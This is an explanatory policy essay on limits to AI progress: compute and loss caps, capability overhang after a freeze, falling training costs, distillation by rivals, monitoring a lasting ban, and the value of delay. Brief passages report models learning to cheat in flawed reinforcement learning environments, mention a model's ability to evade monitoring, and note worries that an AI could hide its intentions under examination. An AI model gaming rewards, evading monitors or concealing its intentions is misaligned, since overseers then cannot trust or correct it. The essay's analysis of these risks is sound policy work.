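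That shift could also make models more dangerous. A badly designed reinforcement learning task can teach a model to cheat. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Companies could also make their loss look worse without making their models weaker. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity because it rules out text that occurs, but it could still be extremely capable. A regulator would probably notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Regulators also can't directly compare OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's, because each company measures them on its own code.

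Training compute has similar weaknesses. Epoch AI notes that stages of training differ in how much capability they add per unit of compute. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each to train. That is less than a tenth of one outside estimate for frontier models, 10^27 FLOP, and below the threshold in California's SB 53.

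Besides loss, Kaplan would track a trained model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. The speedup is the most relevant to recursive self-improvement, but METR's estimate for Anthropic had such a wide range that it would be hard to base a law on a similar estimate. Using several measures would make a limit harder to cheat, as long as exceeding any one of them triggered it.

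### When a limit ends

Companies could use the time under a limit to prepare for its end. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that a limit on pretraining would leave them free to look for better training methods. They could also stockpile chips. Capability might then jump when the limit ended.

An overhang is the amount by which leading companies could quickly improve their systems if the rules allowed it. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for such a jump. First, either the limit has to end suddenly or companies have to evade it. Second, progress has to be able to return to roughly where it would have been without the limit.

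Suppose capability rises by 5 points a year, 2 from larger training runs and 3 from better methods. Governments freeze the size of training runs for three years, then lift the limit all at once. In the full catch-up case, companies keep buying chips and improving their methods during the freeze, and within six months of its end they complete a run as large as they would have without it. In the partial case, they buy fewer chips during the freeze and later recover only half of the lost growth in training runs. They also run fewer experiments, so better methods add only 2 points a year during the freeze.

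| Time since the limit began | No limit | Full catch-up | Partial catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years, when the limit ends | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| 3.5 years | 17.5 | 17.5 | 11 |
| Delay remaining at 3.5 years | None | None | About 16 months |

With full catch-up, the limit causes no lasting delay, and capability rises 8.5 points in six months instead of the usual 2.5. People would have very little time to notice new dangers and respond. With partial catch-up, capability still rises twice as fast as usual in those six months, but a substantial delay remains.

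Companies would probably catch up only partly after the limit ended. Better methods come from experiments, which need chips, so companies would still have to run the experiments they had missed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the link between computing power and AI progress using time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete by how long a person would need to do them. In this model, if growth in computing power falls by half, growth in time horizons does too, so time horizons that had been doubling every six months would double every twelve. The model assumes that AI can't set off runaway progress through better software alone. If it can, the whole argument for partial catch-up is weaker.

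Large training runs also take time to prepare. Epoch AI expects every tenfold increase in computing power to lengthen the time between a project's start and its release. Investors tend to commit money in stages, checking the returns from one generation of models before paying for the next. A company that had missed several generations could not immediately build the data centers it would otherwise have had.

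These reasons apply less to a research compute cap that lets companies keep buying chips for their customers. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company could raise the research share from 19 percent back to 64 percent as soon as the cap ended, more than tripling its research compute. It might hesitate, because its customers would lose service and it would lose revenue. It would also still need time to run the experiments it had not run under the cap. The end of a short waiting period would give the company much less, only the use of a model a few months newer than the one it had.

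Governments could reduce the jump by raising a limit gradually. In the full catch-up example, they could let training runs grow at twice their normal rate after the freeze. Capability would then rise by 7 points a year, and the 6-point gap would take three years to close instead of six months. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends caps or taxes that governments can adjust, partly because nobody knows in advance when extra time will be most valuable. A pause that begins and ends too early may add no time during the most dangerous period, and could even shorten that period.

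## Why might a limit delay advanced AI but not prevent it?

A limit on AI could stay in force forever and still fail if people found a way to build the forbidden system with fewer chips or in a country outside the agreement. Some people expect this to happen to any limit on a useful technology. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) called the general idea the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

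Bostrom argues that a capability can usually be reached by more than one route. If nobody pursues the direct route, general advances in knowledge and instruments eventually make the capability so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough. Laws and funding then affect when a capability arrives, but not whether it does. Human-level AI seems to be such a capability, because the human brain shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible.

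The conjecture does not apply if development efforts effectively cease, so stopping them could still prevent advanced AI. But Bostrom means efforts across science and technology in general, so ending AI research alone would not be enough. Chipmakers and neuroscientists, for example, would go on making AI easier to build. Ten years later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he wrote that halting all technological development was hardly realistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently.

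The conjecture may also be false. Bostrom gives two ways this could happen. A technology could be physically possible but too difficult for anyone to develop, or people could never develop one that was within their reach. A permanent, successful ban on superintelligence would be an example of the second. So the conjecture can't be used to prove that such a ban would fail, since anyone who thinks the ban could work already has a reason to reject the conjecture. It is more useful as a warning that a ban has to keep working while the technology gets easier to develop.

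### How a fixed limit weakens

If AI methods improve at a steady rate, the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

where C₀ is the compute needed today and g is the factor by which methods improve each year. A project with only 1/k of today's compute can reach the same capability after

t = ln k / ln g

years. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho's best guess for g is 10, with an 80 percent chance that it lies between 2 and 50. If it is 10, a project one-tenth the size could match today's best model in a year, and a project one-hundredth the size could do so in two.

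Other estimates differ. Scher and Thiergart used an older figure of 3, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates how quickly the minimum compute needed to match existing models falls, which is the rate that matters most for small projects. One way of averaging the data gives 60, but Scher's overall guess is 20.

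| Yearly improvement in methods | Wait for a project with 1/10 of the compute | With 1/100 | With 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (low end of Ho's range) | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 10 years |
| 3× (used by Scher and Thiergart) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 20× (Scher's guess) | 0.8 years | 1.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 50× (high end of Ho's range) | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |

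The range is wide because the data are poor. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and there is little public information about how much they use after pretraining. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looks for later models that match an earlier model's capability with less compute, but it has only a handful of models for each comparison. In an extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If methods improved fivefold every month, they would improve about 240-million-fold in a year, which is implausible.

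Cheaper chips also help small projects. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the amount of computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Combined with a tenfold yearly improvement in methods, that would cut the cost of a given capability by a factor of 13 each year.

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a thousandth of one estimate for the 2026 frontier. If methods improved tenfold a year, developers could match the 2026 frontier without breaking the treaty after three years. Governments would then have to lower the ceiling. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if methods improved until a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. (This is Peter Barnett, a coauthor of the draft treaty, not Matthew Barnett, whose views come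 up below.)

### If nobody could run large experiments

All of these estimates come from years in which training runs kept growing. Methods might improve much more slowly if governments banned the largest runs.

The best evidence for this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which compares the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from 6.3 times the LSTM's efficiency at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP, the total efficiency gain from algorithmic changes is more than 20,000-fold. Most of it comes from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

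So the apparently steady stream of discoveries may largely be two old ones that help more as training runs grow. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the apparent gains would have been much smaller without the growth in compute. Small experiments may also fail to show which ideas are worth pursuing. Ho thinks it would probably have been a waste of time to train a model as small as OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to reason step by step.

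The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the result for 10^23 is an extrapolation by a factor of 100,000. They also did not test the effect of better training data, which Ho thinks accounts for much of the progress. In early 2026 Ho noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain if larger runs are the main source of gains. Developers could keep improving their data under a cap on training compute.

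They could also have existing AI agents do part of the research. Scher and Thiergart think this automation could make methods improve faster than they do now. The model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* gives more reason to think a ban would work, since it implies that the length of tasks AI can do would stop growing if computing power did. But the model rules out runaway progress in software, which is what most worries supporters of a ban.

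A ban on large experiments would probably slow the improvement of methods without stopping it. If methods improved twofold a year instead of tenfold, a project with one-hundredth of the compute would need 6.6 years to catch up instead of two. That difference is a good reason to limit the computing power used for experiments as well as the size of the final training run.

### Catching up with the frontier

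Developers behind the frontier can also benefit from the leaders' work. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. Because the best open-weight models are Chinese, that is also roughly how long it takes for a frontier capability to become available for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

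Controlling a dangerous model is much harder than preventing its training. Peter Barnett notes that a model trained on 10,000 to 100,000 chips can run on a few. The weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Even if a company never releases a model, training leaves copies of it on many chips, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

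Running AI also keeps getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on tests has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost between $1 and $4 in two years.

Distillation helps followers catch up. In an early example, researchers trained a small language model, DistilBERT, on the outputs of a larger one. It kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities and needed 3 percent of the training compute.

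In a September 2026 advisory, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

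People disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), an unnamed American official says Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Ho also cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that distillation does not account for all of China's catching up.

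How much Chinese companies depend on distillation affects how long an American slowdown could last. Distillation can bring a model close to the one it learns from, but it is much less useful for surpassing that model. If Chinese companies depend heavily on distillation, they would slow down soon after catching up with the last American model they could learn from, whereas if they rely mainly on their own research, they would overtake it and keep going. So if the American official is right about distillation, there is less reason to fear that China would pull far ahead during an American slowdown.

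### What a lasting ban would have to monitor

As the compute needed to train a dangerous model falls, governments have to monitor ever smaller projects. The draft treaty leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. In a year, such a cluster can do about 5 × 10^23 operations, or 1/2,000 of the estimated training compute of a 2026 frontier model. If better methods cut the compute needed tenfold each year, the cluster could train an equally capable model after about 3.3 years.

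To keep that capability out of reach, governments would then have to make the largest permitted cluster ten times smaller every year. After another 14 months, they would be monitoring single chips. If methods only doubled in efficiency each year, the same two stages would take 11 years and four years. Slowing research therefore greatly limits how much hardware governments have to monitor, but it requires them to monitor researchers.

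Developers might also link many small clusters over the internet to do one large training run. Peter Barnett suggests that governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or by asking internet providers to look for unusual data traffic. He thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would need some restrictions on research.

Barnett also rates how hard various setbacks would be to reverse. Engineers could fix a flaw that let someone fool the equipment that monitors chips. Gathering up chips that had spread around the world would be difficult, and undoing a discovery that makes training more efficient would be almost impossible. Since nobody can predict which advance will make restraint unworkable, he recommends that governments start early with measures that cost little, such as requiring new chips to report their location and encouraging small buyers to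 rent computing power instead of owning it.

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* describes what a ban on a very cheap and dangerous technology could lead to. Bostrom compares inventing to pulling balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. If it let almost anyone cause mass destruction, governments would need to be able to prevent nearly every attempt, in every country.

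Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings and alerts an officer if the wearer does something suspicious. At $140 per person per year, monitoring eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, less than 1 percent of the world's economic output.

The greater harm would be to freedom. Rulers could use the system to protect themselves from rebellion, and people who knew they were being recorded might stop saying anything unconventional. A world government strong enough to make every country take part could also fall under the control of a harmful ideology, leaving no other country as an example of something better. Bostrom doesn't say whether, overall, the protection would be worth these dangers.

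Bostrom does not claim that AI requires such a system, and frontier AI in 2026 does not, because nobody can train it at home. He also thinks narrower limits can make sense. For example, he would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, since it could make nuclear weapons easier to build. A limit on AI could begin by monitoring a few hundred large data centers, and it would become as intrusive as Bostrom's example only if training became extremely cheap. Supporters of a limit today would still have to decide how far they would let the monitoring spread before abandoning the limit.

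### The case that a ban could last

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that a ban might be easier to start than to end. He estimates a 10 to 50 percent chance that restrictions with no fixed end date will delay advanced AI by more than ten years. By advanced AI he means systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. He thinks such a long pause would probably do more harm than good.

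Barnett describes three ways it could happen. Governments could write an indefinite ban into law, as many have done for human cloning. They could also keep extending a temporary ban. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany suspended some of its nuclear plants for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close all of the country's plants. Or governments could make the rules so strict that they amount to a ban. Building nuclear plants has remained legal in the United States, but when Barnett wrote, the country's nuclear capacity had barely changed since 1990.

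A pause on AI could be especially hard to end if companies first had to prove their systems were safe. Many researchers worry that an AI could hide its intentions even under close examination. Matthew Barnett doubts that anyone could meet a strict standard of proof within decades. Governments would also have a reason to put off ending the pause, because AI capability could jump afterward, and the jump could grow the longer they waited. People who feared for their jobs might want to keep the pause even if the original danger had passed.

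He contrasts moratoriums that ended quickly, such as the one on recombinant DNA, with others that became permanent. He counts the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests among the permanent ones, but it collapsed before the parties agreed on a lasting ban, which weakens the example.

Nuclear power is good evidence that a democracy can give up a valuable technology for decades, but weaker evidence that the world can. Germany's decision to give up nuclear power did not stop China from building reactors, and it did not need to, because a Chinese reactor does little harm to Germans. A national ban on AI, however, would protect a country only from its own developers. Interest in a restricted technology can also revive when it becomes more valuable. In 2024, Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for its data centers from a reactor at Three Mile Island that had closed five years earlier.

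Matthew Barnett doubts that countries could keep up an AI pause for more than a few decades without a global police state. He compares this to getting rid of tax havens, which governments have tried repeatedly, even though each country that becomes a haven attracts money from the rest. A country that built advanced AI while the others held back could gain far more than a tax haven does.

He also estimates, from one figure for the computation in a human brain, that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10^24 FLOP. That is the draft treaty's ceiling, and a cluster of 16 H100s could perform that much computation in two years. Nobody knows how to train AI that efficiently, and it could take a very long time to find out. But the brain runs on about 12 watts and did not evolve to be cheap to build in a modern economy, so there is little reason to think that AI must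 always cost more than a brain.

One reader replied that people would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted totalitarianism. Matthew Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies, and that totalitarian states had enormous influence in the 20th century. The reader's objection is a good reason not to fear that a pause would produce a world police state, but it also supports the view that the pause would eventually end. Most governments could accept data center inspections for a long time, but far fewer would accept inspections of every home computer.

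### How delay could become prevention

A delay can prevent a disaster without preventing advanced AI. Suppose a limit holds for ten years and researchers learn how to build superintelligence safely in the ninth. Governments could then lift the limit, and nobody would have built the dangerous version. Another reader suggested to Matthew Barnett that governments could keep banning unsafe systems while research continued, and allow particular kinds of AI once experts were satisfied. Barnett replied that he had no objection to rules that prevent dangerous AI, if people know how to write them, but that this isn't what most people mean by a moratorium.

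Bostrom makes the same point about technology in general. Even if people will eventually build every possible technology, the order still matters, because it is better to have a defense before the weapon it protects against. An invention that comes later may also reach a society better able to handle it.

Governments could use a delay to build the institutions that a longer limit needs. They could train inspectors, track chips and learn whether their rivals keep small promises. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty grew stronger in this way.

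A limit can also become harder to keep over time. Peter Barnett expects people to become more dependent on AI, and AI companies to gain more political influence. More countries may learn to make advanced chips. A war between the United States and China could end any cooperation on AI and increase the pressure to build it.

Whether institutions improve quickly enough depends largely on how fast the limit weakens. If methods improve tenfold a year, the draft treaty's ceiling would keep developers below the 2026 frontier for only three years. Diplomats took 24 years to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention. A limit on training compute alone would therefore probably fail before permanent institutions were ready. A limit that also slowed research might last long enough.

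### What a delay is worth

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, while the AI Futures Project thinks many years are necessary. They differ partly because they have different goals. Suppose AI has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and safety work removes half of the remaining risk each year. The risk would fall to 5 percent after two years, but it would take more than five years to fall below half a percent. If safety work removed only a fifth of the remaining risk each year, reaching those levels would take about six years and more than 16 years.

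Amodei and Lifland disagree about how quickly safety research can go. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Lifland does not believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI. He says he has taken into account the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, but he calls those plans nebulous.

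Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI were delayed by a year, some people would die of diseases that it would otherwise have cured in time.

A rough calculation shows how much safer a delay must make AI to outweigh the deaths that AI could have prevented in the meantime. About 62 million people die each year, or roughly three-quarters of 1 percent of the world's population. On the very generous assumption that safe AI would prevent all of these deaths, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than three-quarters of a percentage point. A ten-year delay would have to cut that chance by about 7.5 points. If AI would prevent only half of all deaths, the required reductions would be half as large.

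By this measure, a delay that reduced the risk from 20 percent to 5 percent would be worthwhile even if it took ten years. If AI could prevent every death, a ten-year delay that reduced the risk from 5 percent to 1 percent would not be worthwhile. The calculation gives every death equal weight and leaves out AI's other benefits, such as higher incomes.

In *The AI Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* (2023), the economist Charles Jones takes income into account. In a simple version of his model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10 percent but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction. Society decides how many years to use AI before stopping for good and keeping the gains. It should stop when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, because the 10 percent gain from another year is then worth as much as the 1 percent risk. Jones estimates that a year of life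 in the United States is currently worth about six times a year's consumption.

How soon society should stop using AI depends on how much people value extra consumption as they get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their well-being, society should use AI for 40 years. Consumption would then be 55 times as high, but with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If extra consumption loses its value faster, society should stop much sooner. Under one common assumption, it would stop after about four and a half years, with about a 4 percent risk of extinction.

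Jones finds that people should accept much more risk if AI would also help them live longer. In the simple version of the model, however, waiting does not make AI safer, so that version helps show how much risk the benefits could justify, but not how long to delay to lower the risk.

Matthew Barnett cites Bostrom's earlier argument that, for a utilitarian who counts future generations, delaying technology by more than 10 million years could be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point. The reason is that a civilization spread across many galaxies could contain an enormous number of people, and almost all of them would live after the delay.

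Matthew Barnett objects that this treats people alive today as replaceable and assumes that a civilization emerging after such a long delay would be just as valuable as one that might emerge soon. He finds that assumption odd coming from people who worry that human values are fragile, since those values could change a great deal over a million years even without AI. His objection is strong against delays of many thousands of years but weak against a delay of ten, because people alive today already have enough reason to want ten extra years if that time would make AI much safer.
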